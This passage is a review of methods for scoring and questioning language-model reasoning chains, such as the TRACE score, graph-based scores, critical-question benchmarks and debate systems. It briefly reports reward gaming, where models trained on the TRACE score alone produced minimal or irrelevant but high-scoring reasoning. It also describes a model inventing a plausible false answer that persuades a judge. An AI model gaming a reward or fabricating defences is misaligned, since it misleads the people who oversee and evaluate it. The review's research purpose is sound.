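The checkers described so far try to judge whether a step is right, which usually takes labelled data, a large model or a solver. Another approach needs fewer resources. It looks only at the role each sentence plays in the argument, such as giving evidence or drawing a conclusion, and scores the chain by its pattern of roles. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) does this with Toulmin's six parts of an argument and two labels from psychology. The TRACE score needs no reference answer, and models tend to score higher on benchmarks where they are more accurate. There is much weaker evidence that a low score indicates bad reasoning.

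### How the TRACE score works

A program splits the chain into sentences, and a small language model, TRACE-DeBERTa, gives each sentence whichever of eight labels apply. The monitoring and evaluation labels come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

| Label | What the sentence does | Sentence score with this label alone | F1 of the classifier |
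|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States a conclusion or answer | 1 | 0.662 |
| Data | Gives a fact or observation | 1 | 0.663 |
| Warrant | Connects the evidence to a claim | 1 | 0.547 |
| Backing | Supports the warrant, for example with a theorem | 1 | 0.685 |
| Qualifier | Expresses certainty or uncertainty | 0 | 0.821 |
| Rebuttal | Raises an objection, exception or alternative | 0 | 0.619 |
| Monitoring | Checks progress or notices an error | 0 | 0.675 |
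| Evaluation | Judges whether the reasoning is correct | 1 | 0.654 |

Kim and Yang trained the classifier on about 100,000 sentences that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had labelled. They tested it on 400 sentences labelled by three researchers. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the eight labels, was 0.666. It did best on qualifiers, which have obvious markers such as "probably", and worst on warrants, which writers often leave implicit. The researchers' agreement was 0.672 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kim and Yang infer that the classifier is close to the limit set by human disagreement, but kappa and F1 are different measures, so their similar values don't show this.

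*State validity*, one of the score's two components, is the average of the sentence scores. A sentence scores 1 if its labels match one of ten allowed states. Five are the single labels with a 1 in the table, and the other five are claim with data, claim with evaluation, data with warrant, warrant with backing, and backing with evaluation. Any other labeled sentence scores its highest overlap with an allowed state, which is the number of labels they share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. For example, a sentence labeled "claim, qualifier" shares one of two labels with "claim", so it scores 0.5. A sentence with no label scores 0.

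*Transition coherence* concerns the moves between neighbouring sentences, skipping those without labels. If a sentence has several labels, each combination with a label of the next sentence counts as one move. The published list sorts the moves as follows:

- Good: from warrant to claim; from claim to backing or evaluation; from backing to claim or evaluation; from monitoring to claim, data, backing or evaluation; from rebuttal to claim or backing.
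- Bad: from monitoring, qualifier or rebuttal to the same label again; between qualifier and monitoring, or qualifier and rebuttal, in either direction.
- Neutral: everything else.

Kim and Yang's text and worked examples also treat the move from data to claim as good, although the list omits it. The two formulas are:

- Transition coherence = ½ × (1 + (good moves − bad moves) ÷ all moves)
- TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

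State validity has the larger weight because Kim and Yang think the flow between sentences hardly matters if the sentences are badly formed.

### A short chain scored by hand

Here is a chain for the insurance case, with labels assigned by hand:

| Sentence | Labels | Sentence score | Moves from the previous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The loss happened on 1 March and the claim arrived on 10 April. | Data | 1 | |
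| 2. Let me count the days carefully. | Monitoring | 0 | 1 neutral |
| 3. The claim arrived 40 days after the loss. | Claim | 1 | 1 good |
| 4. Under the policy, claims must arrive within 30 days. | Backing | 1 | 1 good |
| 5. So the insurer should presumably reject the claim. | Claim, qualifier | 0.5 | 1 good, 1 neutral |

State validity is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. Three of the five moves are good and none is bad, so transition coherence is ½ × (1 + 3/5) = 0.8. The TRACE score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.73. Only two of the 273 averages that Kim and Yang report for a model on a benchmark are higher.

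If sentence 3 said "25 days" instead of "40 days", the count would be wrong, and the chain would end with a claim rejected as late even though 25 days is within the limit. Sentence 3 would still be labeled a claim and every other label would stay the same, so the score would still be 0.73.

A better chain can also get a lower score. One such chain restores the 40 days, adds "However, the insurer waived the limit in writing" before the last sentence, and changes the conclusion to "So lateness is presumably no reason to reject the claim". The new sentence is a rebuttal and scores 0, which reduces state validity to 3.5 ÷ 6, or 0.58. The move from rebuttal to qualifier counts as bad, so transition coherence falls to 0.67. The TRACE score drops to 0.61, even though this chain covers the exception that the first one left out. So TRACE penalises two parts of Toulmin's own model, the qualifier and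 the rebuttal.

### Correlation with accuracy

Kim and Yang ran seven models on 39 benchmarks, with up to 100 questions from each, and scored 26,320 chains. For each of the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the average TRACE score with the share of correct answers. The correlation was r = 0.741, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between chain length and accuracy was −0.147. Kim and Yang had tried many sets of good and bad moves and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy, so the TRACE correlation would probably be somewhat lower on new benchmarks.

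Difficulty explains part of this correlation. Models hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard questions, so average score and accuracy would fall together even if hesitant chains were no worse than fluent ones on the same question. GPT-OSS-120B averages 0.751 on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, where it gets 99% right, and 0.497 on graduate-level questions about literature and the arts, where it gets 41% right. Kim and Yang also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 within each model, but these don't control for difficulty, which still varies between benchmarks.

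Comparing different models on the same benchmark holds difficulty constant. On the AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same average TRACE score (0.581 and 0.582), but DeepSeek-R1 solves 92% of the problems and Claude solves 32%. The next table shows the correlation across the seven models for each group of benchmarks, calculated from the published averages.

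| Benchmarks | Material | Correlation across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | −0.16 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | −0.05 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in many subjects | 0.29 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.32 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many academic subjects | 0.53 |
| MMLU | College science, mathematics and medicine | 0.71 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.92 |

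Only GPQA exceeds the overall figure of 0.741. Seven models are too few for precise estimates, and most of them get nearly everything right on ARC and GSM8K, so there is little variation in accuracy to correlate with the score. Even so, the score is a poor guide to which model is better at a given task, except perhaps in some of the sciences.

To find bad reasoning, the score must differ between individual chains. In all six subject areas, chains with correct answers had higher average scores than chains with wrong ones, by between 0.038 (business, economics and law) and 0.071 (natural sciences). How useful such a gap is depends on how widely the scores vary. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, these gaps would give an AUROC of about 61% to 69%. The real figure could be higher or lower, and the averages combine easy and hard questions.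 The comparison also groups chains by their final answers, so it doesn't show whether the score can find a faulty step.

Kim and Yang also tested the score on open-ended tasks, where GPT-4.1 judged which of two models had given the better response. GPT-4.1 preferred the response with the higher TRACE score in 64.37% of mathematics comparisons, 55.78% of coding comparisons and 50% of creative writing comparisons, which is no better than guessing. In mathematics, predicting that the response with the shorter chain would win would have worked almost as well. One of their baselines made the opposite prediction and was right 36.78% of the time, so, barring ties, the shorter-chain rule would have been right 63.22% of the time. These percentages fit a sample of 87 comparisons, in which the two rules would differ by one correct prediction.

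### High scores for wrong answers and low scores for right ones

Kim and Yang state that TRACE measures an argument's structure, not its correctness. They call a high score for a wrong answer a false positive. In their example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on a chemistry question about oxygen. The model correctly worked out that oxygen is a weaker oxidant in basic solutions. It then argued that acids supply protons, that protons speed up the reaction, and that oxygen therefore reacts faster in acid. The reaction is slower in acid. The false premise was labeled "backing" and received full marks, as did the sentences built on it. Other causes of false positives that Kim and Yang identify include arithmetic mistakes, misread questions and outdated knowledge.

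A false negative is a low score for a right answer. GPT-OSS-20B correctly diagnosed a patient with schizophreniform disorder but scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute this to hesitant reasoning and suggest that the model recalled the answer instead of working it out. That may be true, but part of the low score comes from a sentence that rules out another diagnosis because the case mentions no acute stress. Doctors should rule out alternatives, and Kim and Yang mark this sentence as valid, but it scores 0 because its only label is "rebuttal".

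Lee and Hockenmaier's *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* sorts the criteria for judging a chain into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Of the four, coherence is closest to what TRACE measures. TRACE cannot check facts or whether a claim follows from the backing before it.

Kim and Yang's case for the score is mainly practical. Many open-ended questions have no reference answer, and labels for individual steps are expensive. TRACE-DeBERTa has 184 million parameters and takes about 2 seconds per chain on a graphics processor, compared with about 4 for an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters. It also runs on an ordinary processor in about 10 seconds. Because the scoring follows fixed rules, a user can see which sentences lost points. In a press release from KISTI, the Korean research institute where they work, Yang says that TRACE can show where a model reasoned logically and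 where it was uncertain. The score locates expressions of uncertainty, which could help a reader decide which parts of a long chain to read first. Kim and Yang recommend using it alongside other methods and advise caution with factual recall, code and narrative.

### TRACE as a training reward

Kim and Yang also used the TRACE score to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and training made the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer earned 2 points, and the TRACE score and a bonus for length could each add at most 1 point. Rewarding only answers and length raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 74.75% to 77.86%, and adding TRACE raised it to 84.69%. On ARC-Challenge, which the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 55.80% to 57.93% without TRACE and to 59.90% with it.

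A gain of nearly 7 percentage points on GSM8K is large, but it doesn't show that the score measures whether reasoning is correct, because the answers still had to be right. When Kim and Yang rewarded only the TRACE score, the model's chains shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When they added the length bonus but still didn't reward correct answers, the model wrote well-structured but factually irrelevant reasoning. Such reasoning can score well because the formula gives the maximum score of 1 to any chain that alternates between backing and claims, whatever its sentences are about.

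The gain may also have come from adding any extra signal at all. If all four solutions to a problem are correct, a reward for answers is the same for all of them, so any additional signal gives the model something to learn from. The length bonus also provides such a signal, but it changes very little once a chain has a few dozen sentences. Comparing TRACE with a reward that only penalises hedging words would help show how much the argumentative roles contribute.

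An experiment with an even smaller model also suggests that rewards for steps need to be combined with rewards for answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. When all of the reward came from the reasoning process, the reasoning chains got a validity score of 0.22 on a sample of 45 questions, and many contained contradictions. When the final answer was given a tenth of the weight, the score was 0.60.

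### Scores from graphs of the whole chain

TRACE considers only neighbouring sentences, but a step often depends on something much earlier. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns the whole chain into a graph. It uses eight labels for steps, such as planning, fact, reasoning and reflection, and 14 for the links between them, such as "infer", "verify", "support" and "attack". Pairs of annotators labelled 31 chains and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for links. Gemini models then labelled another 1,260 chains. On the hand-labelled chains, the models reached an F1 of 0.87 for steps but only 0.65 for links.

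Lee and colleagues used the graphs to find out what happens to mistakes. An LLM judge marked the erroneous steps in chains by three reasoning models:

- 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning.
- 6.0% had a path to a final answer that was nevertheless correct.
- 14.4% had a path to a wrong final answer.

The exact shares are uncertain because a missed link can make a mistake look unused. But if they are roughly right, predicting the answer and finding the errors are quite different tasks. A checker that found every error would mostly flag steps that didn't affect the result, and a score could predict the answers well while missing most of the errors.

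In the graphs, steps that the model commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% for steps it criticised. Hesitation is therefore a sign of possible error, as TRACE assumes. But nearly half of the criticised steps were correct, so penalising doubt also penalises many correct steps.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for difficulty by generating 16 chains for each question and comparing only chains for the same question. They measured the *failed-step fraction*, the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draw the graphs and mark these attempts. In all ten models they tested, chains with a lower fraction were more often correct, in both mathematics and science. Shorter chains and chains with less reviewing also did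 better in most models, but less consistently.

They then had each model write 64 solutions to every problem in AIME 2025. Choosing the solution with the lowest failed-step fraction gave an accuracy roughly 5% to 13% higher than choosing at random. This shows only that the measure predicts success, though Feng, Kempe and colleagues treat it as causal evidence. A second experiment gives stronger causal evidence. They took chains with wrong answers, cut each one off after a failed attempt, and let the model continue with or without that attempt in the text. For DeepSeek-R1, removing the first failed attempt raised the share of correct continuations from 21% to 29%, and removing the last raised it from 10% to 24%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gains were 8 and 11 percentage points. Failed attempts thus seem to mislead models even after the models have abandoned them.

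"Failed" here means abandoned, not incorrect. A chain that reaches a wrong answer without any abandoned steps has a failed-step fraction of 0, as the 25-day chain in the insurance case does.

In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to assess the quality of reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer. They collected pairs of chains that both reached the right answer to the same problem, and turned each chain into a graph. DeepSeek-V3.2 then picked the chain in each pair that was better organised and had clearer, better-justified steps. A reward model trained on these preferences matched 88.6% of held-out preferences. This figure measures how well the reward model imitates DeepSeek's preferences, not whether those preferences are right.

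The reward model was still useful for choosing answers, although it was trained only on chains with correct answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 Qwen3-8B solutions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.7% to 64.0%. When Zhang and colleagues combined the model's score with the reward for correct answers in training, average accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points. Their formula multiplies the two, so a wrong answer gets no reward however well structured its reasoning is, whereas Kim and Yang's formula gives a wrong answer more reward if its chain is well structured.

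Another way to score steps is to count how many chains contain them. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merges the graphs of 12 chains from four models. Each step's weight is the share of chains that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises. A step that appears in 8 of 12 chains and whose premises average 0.5 therefore gets a weight of about 0.33. Because the premise weights are averaged, a strong premise can make up for a weak one.

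The method was about as accurate as a simple vote on the final answers (69.4% versus 69.0%), but it also shows where the chains disagree. On one tax question, eight chains wrongly assumed that Alice was the taxpayer, and four did not. The graph keeps the minority's correct reasoning next to the majority's. Parulekar and colleagues call agreement among chains "corroboration, not verification", because several models can make the same mistake.

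### Sanity checks for detectors that read style

A detector given the whole response may be relying only on the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Neither changes the reasoning, so a detector that bases its scores on the reasoning should still separate the originally correct responses from the incorrect ones.

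Several detectors did not. RACE, which compares reasoning paths and answers across several responses, had an AUROC of 24% under FORCE and 59% under REMOVE on graduate-level science questions answered by Gemma 3 27B. A detector based on whether the responses agree in meaning scored exactly 50% under FORCE for all five models on a mathematics benchmark, but reached 77% under REMOVE for GPT-OSS-120B.

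Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector called TRACT, which is unrelated to TRACE. It samples ten chains for each question and measures features of style, such as how often the model asks itself questions, whether hedging increases towards the end, and whether the chains use the same words. Its results were usually almost the same under both tests, partly because it is designed to ignore the steps that state the answer. Its AUROC ranged from 45%, which is no better than chance, to 84%, depending on the model and benchmark, so style can be quite informative, but only in some settings.

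Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test TRACE, but it would probably pass their tests. Replacing the final answer leaves nearly all the labels unchanged, and deleting it removes only a sentence or two from a long chain. Yet TRACE gives the same score to the insurance chain with 40 days and the one with 25. They acknowledge that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient, since a detector can ignore the final answer without checking any of the logic. What is still missing is the reverse test, in which researchers would change a number or a premise so that the reasoning fails, keep the style the same, and see whether the score falls. They could use PRMBench's inserted errors for this.

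## Studies that put objections and critical questions to a chain

A score based on sentence roles would not catch the waiver that defeats argument A in the insurance case. A supervisor could catch it by asking whether there is an exception to the time limit. Researchers have begun to automate this kind of questioning, sometimes also to make a model revise its answer. The general procedure has four steps:

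1. Identify the type of argument. "The claim arrived 40 days after the loss, so the insurer should reject it" is an argument from a rule.
2. Raise the critical questions for that type, along with any other possible defeaters.
3. Collect answers from the model that wrote the step, from documents or from a person.
4. Decide whether the step survives.

Each step of the check can go wrong. If an argument is assigned the wrong type, the wrong questions are asked, and if a question is missing, the exception it would have revealed stays hidden. A model can also give a plausible but false answer, and the judge can accept it.

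### The TRACE audit schema

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE: An Operational Reasoning Schema for Auditable Agentic Commitments*, specify this procedure in detail. Their TRACE, short for "Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence", is a standard form with 33 fields for recording what a step claims, which objections came up and what became of them. It is different from Kim and Yang's TRACE score.

Any program that fills in the form correctly counts as a "writer". Chang and Chang describe one that first checks whether a passage contains an argument. It then extracts Toulmin's six parts, sorts the claims by type, raises the critical questions and runs any formal tests that apply. If the stakes justify the extra work, it also stages a debate to find more objections. Finally, it uses Dung's theory to work out which arguments withstand the objections and gives one of five verdicts: accept, qualify,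 revise, defer or reject.

The form also records who supplied each of Toulmin's parts. A part is *stated* if it is in the text, *elicited* if the author supplied it when asked, and *reconstructed* if the evaluator had to supply it. It can also be *absent* or *contradicted*. This matters because an evaluator can make a weak argument look good by filling in its gaps. The charity delta is the share of the essential parts that the evaluator reconstructed, weighted by how much support each part provides.

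Here are the main fields of a record for argument A, filled in by hand. The file contains the waiver and nothing against the person who signed it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `claim_text` | The insurer should reject the claim because it arrived late |
| `claim_type` | Legal |
| `argument_scheme` | Argument from a rule |
| `premises` | The loss happened on 1 March, and the claim arrived on 10 April, 40 days later |
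| `warrants` | The insurer rejects claims that arrive after 30 days |
| `role_states` | Claim and grounds stated, warrant elicited, backing reconstructed, qualifier and rebuttal absent |
| `evidence` | The two dates in the file, the 30-day clause, the signed waiver |
| `criticisms` | Is there an exception? Yes, the waiver. Is the clause valid? Yes. Did the policyholder receive the terms? Yes. Does another rule exclude this one? None found. |
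| `defeaters` | The insurer waived the limit in writing |
| `attack_graph` | The waiver undercuts this step, and nothing attacks the waiver |
| `missing` | A reply to the waiver |
| `repair` | Withdraw lateness as a reason and check whether the policy excludes the damage |
| `final_status` | Reject |

The verdict applies only to the argument from lateness, and the argument from excluded damage, D, gets its own record. If someone later shows that the signer had no authority, the writer adds a revision in which argument A stands again, and the earlier version remains in the history. The verdict "defer" would suit D while the two surveyors disagree about the cause of the damage. A deferral must name the evidence that could settle the matter, such as a third inspection.

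Chang and Chang separate the verdict from the action that follows. For example, a claims system reads the record, decides whether to send a rejection letter, and logs its decision in the record. It could withhold the letter even after an "accept" verdict if the sum is large, but it may not make a lasting change unless a record with a verdict exists.

The paper's worked example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better in mathematics. The writer splits it into three claims. The writer provisionally accepts that these pupils do better, but defers on whether the lessons cause the improvement, since family income could explain both. The writer rejects the conclusion about funding as stated because it relies on the unproven causal claim. In the attack graph, one reply to the objection about income is that some studies control for it. This reply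 fails because the controls are only partial, so the objection stands.

Formal tests take priority over critical questions when both address the same point. For example, a calculator settles whether 40 days passed. Debate takes the most computation, so the writer uses it only for arguments that seem to need it. If 30% of passages contain an argument and 10% of those arguments go to debate, only 3% of all passages lead to a debate.

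Chang and Chang present a specification and report no performance results. They acknowledge that the checks test whether the fields are consistent, not whether they are true, so a writer that invents a waiver can pass them all. They also list results that would count against their design, such as a single model call producing equally good records at a similar cost. The verdict on A also depends on somebody asking about exceptions and finding the waiver, so the first question is whether models can find such objections.

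### Do models find the objections that matter?

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 passages from political debates, a BBC programme and online discussions. They produced about 5,000 questions by filling in Walton's templates and prompting Llama 3 70B. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 61% of the questions *useful*, meaning that the answer could challenge an argument in the passage, 23% valid but unhelpful, and 16% invalid, for example because they were off topic or would fit any text. In the last trial round before the full labelling, the annotators' agreement was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa.

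Eleven models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. On average, 57% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful, compared with 42% from the weakest, a small DeepSeek model. These figures are slightly low because any question that matched no labelled question counted as not useful. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

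Half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which was to ask what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also relied on a template about evidence, but it was better at choosing which claims to question.

The benchmark measures something like precision, the share of questions that are useful. A checker of reasoning chains also needs recall, because three useful questions about argument A can all miss the waiver. Under the benchmark's rules, a question about the waiver would even be invalid, because it introduces a concept that is not in the passage when a model's one-line argument mentions only lateness. For a reasoning chain, the questioner should see the whole file as well as the step.

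A fixed list of questions doesn't solve the problem either. In their earlier paper, Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that only 52 of 207 valid questions written by models were also in the sets derived from Walton's schemes. A checker that used only those sets would have missed the other 155. Combining the models' questions with the scheme-based ones makes sense, but the combined list may still be incomplete.

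Models were also poor at recognising good questions. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked three models to label questions directly, none reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.1 against human labels. The best automatic method instead had Claude 3.5 Sonnet match each new question to one that people had already labelled. It reached 0.41 once there were enough labelled questions to match against.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition that used the same test passages. The organisers scored each question by its similarity to the labelled ones, and people judged any question without a close match. This meant an objection missing from the labelled set could still earn credit, which purely automatic matching doesn't allow.

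Safety engineers have tried something similar with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. CoDefeater, an early attempt from 2024, used language models to look for defeaters, the objections that would undermine such an argument. In initial results on two systems, the models found both known defeaters and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen.

One way to test such a method is to compare the model's list of objections with one made by analysts. This comparison gives no credit for objections the analysts missed, though the most valuable objection may be among them. If the model reproduces the analysts' list perfectly, they learn nothing new. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) questions how much identifying defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis, and at what cost.

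The alternative is to have people rate the objections, but raters often disagree. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had rated how well each defeater identified the flaw, the part of the argument it affected and the reason it mattered. They gave 0 for missing, 1 for generic and 2 for specific and reasonable. One defeater objected that the collider relies entirely on one system to detect beam loss. It scored 2 for the flaw and the location but 1 for the reason, which was only that the system might fail.

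Cohen's kappa between the reviewers ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The formula is (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). For the reasons in the cruise control case, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so they would be expected to agree on 57% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. Because the reviewers agreed about as often as expected by chance, their agreement provides almost no information about which reasons were better.

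Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers to rate the flaws and the reasons, mainly using defeaters that the two reviewers had rated alike, and tested them on those the reviewers had rated differently. The average F1 was 0.84 against both reviewers' ratings together, but the preferred classifier's F1 was only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. Matching either reviewer seems to be enough for the combined score, which makes it easier to achieve.

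They conclude that the classifier reduces subjectivity, but it gave the top mark in 92% of the test ratings, compared with 55% and 68% for the two reviewers. A classifier that always gave the top mark would be perfectly consistent but useless for choosing between objections. The test set also consisted mostly of cases on which the reviewers disagreed, so the classifier's agreement with them was bound to look good compared with their agreement with each other.

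*ArgBench* (2026) reports a similar leaning in one model, Mistral-22b, which favoured positive or high labels in almost all of the paper's argumentation tasks. A judge with this leaning would readily accept both weak objections and weak answers to critical questions. Even the best models had considerable room for improvement at judging argument quality.

### Nine models defend their own verdicts

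Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, ran the whole procedure on nine models. They used 200 moral dilemmas without a clearly preferred answer, so they could not score the verdicts as right or wrong. Instead, they measured how well each model could defend its verdict, in four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote before the verdict from the justification it gave afterwards, and put each through the remaining phases.
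2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main type of argument, usually from a list of 13 of Walton's schemes, and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently judge the defence.

The judges scored each answer on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether its claims are acceptable, relevant, and sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They then scored the whole defence on the same criteria. The results use marks of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a defence failed if it got 0 on any criterion. The judges also rated *commitment stability*, or how firmly the model kept to its position, but this did not affect the average score or whether a defence failed.

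Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges make 7,200 possible sets of scores, which the study calls cells. GPT-5.4's encrypted reasoning removed 400 cells, and refusals and technical errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778.

| Model | Average score | Commitment stability | Cells with a failure | Same type of argument in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.0% | Not available |
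| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.91 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

Most models gave good defences. Irrelevant answers were very rare, and most failures came from inadequate grounds or from a defence that did not address every question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both averaged 0.79, but Claude failed in over half of its cells and DeepSeek in about one in 25. Claude's claims were among the most acceptable, but its defences often seemed insufficient as a whole.

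Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong ones, but they contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps". Models contradicted or abandoned their original argument outright in only 2.1% of cells. More often, they kept their conclusion but added conditions to it after being given the questions.

The two judges agreed on whether a defence failed in 89.6% of 3,389 comparisons, and people settled the other 352. Because most defences passed, much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Two judges who each failed a random 18% of defences, the overall failure rate, would agree about 70% of the time. Agreement was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71%) and Llama 3.3 (70%), which together account for about two thirds of all failures.

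Both judges were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the critical questions too, so it had influence at two points. Neither judge showed much sign of favouring its own defences. GPT-5.4 rated Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did, and the judges disagreed on only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences. Judges from other companies would still be a better test. Llama's result has a separate problem: the model often did not follow the required answer format, so the judges scored text that was poorly separated.

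#### Reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the justification

Henselmans and colleagues found that models' reasoning was easier to defend than the polished justification that followed it. They compared the two in the eight models whose reasoning, or a provider's summary of it, they could score. The reasoning did better on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where both were near the maximum. The differences were small, between 0.017 and 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the criteria that counted towards the score.

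The set-up may explain part of this advantage. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back into the conversation before asking about it. A model could therefore see both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending its justification. The reasoning was also longer for most models, but length probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since Claude's reasoning summary did better than its justification despite being shorter. The researchers have not measured how much the extra text helped, which they could do by pasting the justification back in the same way.

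The type of argument changed between reasoning and justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas for every model, and in 42% for Llama 3.3. Arguments that weighed actions against values made up about 72% of arguments in the reasoning and 67% in the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. Someone who read only the justifications would therefore overestimate how much the written reasoning relied on consequences.

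Some of these changes may come from the judge instead of the models. A single judge model assigned every type, and it had to choose the most prominent one even when a text contained several. If it would label the same text differently when run again, part of the 20% is noise, though random errors would not easily explain why arguments from consequences doubled.

### Debate with typed attacks

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a system in which several copies of a language model argue from different philosophical positions. Each agent maintains a graph of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives every node a strength between 0 and 1. A challenger attacks a particular node, drawing on the three attack types of ASPIC+, and the defender can refute the challenge, concede or defer.

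The attack type shows what a reply has to address. In the insurance case, more evidence for the arrival date would answer an attack on that premise but would not answer the waiver, which undercuts the inference.

A separate model, the adjudicator, scores each side on logic and ethics, then combines the two scores using weights set by the user. A side wins if its combined score is ahead by at least a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the challenge remains unresolved. Suppose the challenger gets 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender gets 0.5 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.1. The challenger wins by 0.3 if only logic counts, and the defender wins by 0.3 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, both get 0.6 and the challenge is unresolved.

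The same thing happened in an experiment on whether free will exists. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates per setting between an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist", with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. The Empiricist did better when the adjudicator considered only logic or both logic and ethics. The Supernaturalist did better when the adjudicator considered only ethics, although its arguments were similar. Winning a debate therefore shows that a position did well by one judge's standards. The policy and the law restrict those standards for an insurance claim, but the choice of judge can decide the outcome of a debate on an open moral question.

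In another experiment, adding a third agent with a different philosophy made all the agents' final positions vary less from one debate to the next, which is a sign of stability rather than accuracy. Giovannelli and Kent chose questions without agreed answers because earlier research had found that debate often does no better than a simple vote on questions that have them. Because of this choice, their results cannot show whether typed attacks lead to more correct conclusions.

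### Defensible reasons and sound reasons

A step may survive questioning because it is sound or because the model is good at answering questions. A model asked about the waiver could reply that the waiver covered only the previous year's claims. A judge who hasn't read the waiver may find this reasonable and relevant, even if the model made it up. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters, so a convincing answer is by itself weak evidence that the step is sound. They also report that the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were consistent with each other, so a model that can defend a verdict may not reach the same one again.

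A failure under questioning is more informative when the fault is a contradiction or a false premise. Henselmans and colleagues recommend their procedure as a minimal filter for such faults. In the insurance case, if a model answers that the claim arrived after 40 days and later answers 25, at least one answer is wrong, and a reader can see this without knowing the right number. But a model's answers can also consistently support a wrong date, and the filter needs access to the file to catch that.

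A concession is harder to interpret, because the same words can correct a mistake or give up a good reason. A model that withdraws argument A after reading the waiver has corrected a mistake, but if the file contains no waiver and the model withdraws A because the questioner sounded doubtful, it has given up a good reason. A refusal to concede is just as ambiguous, since it is right only if the objection is false.

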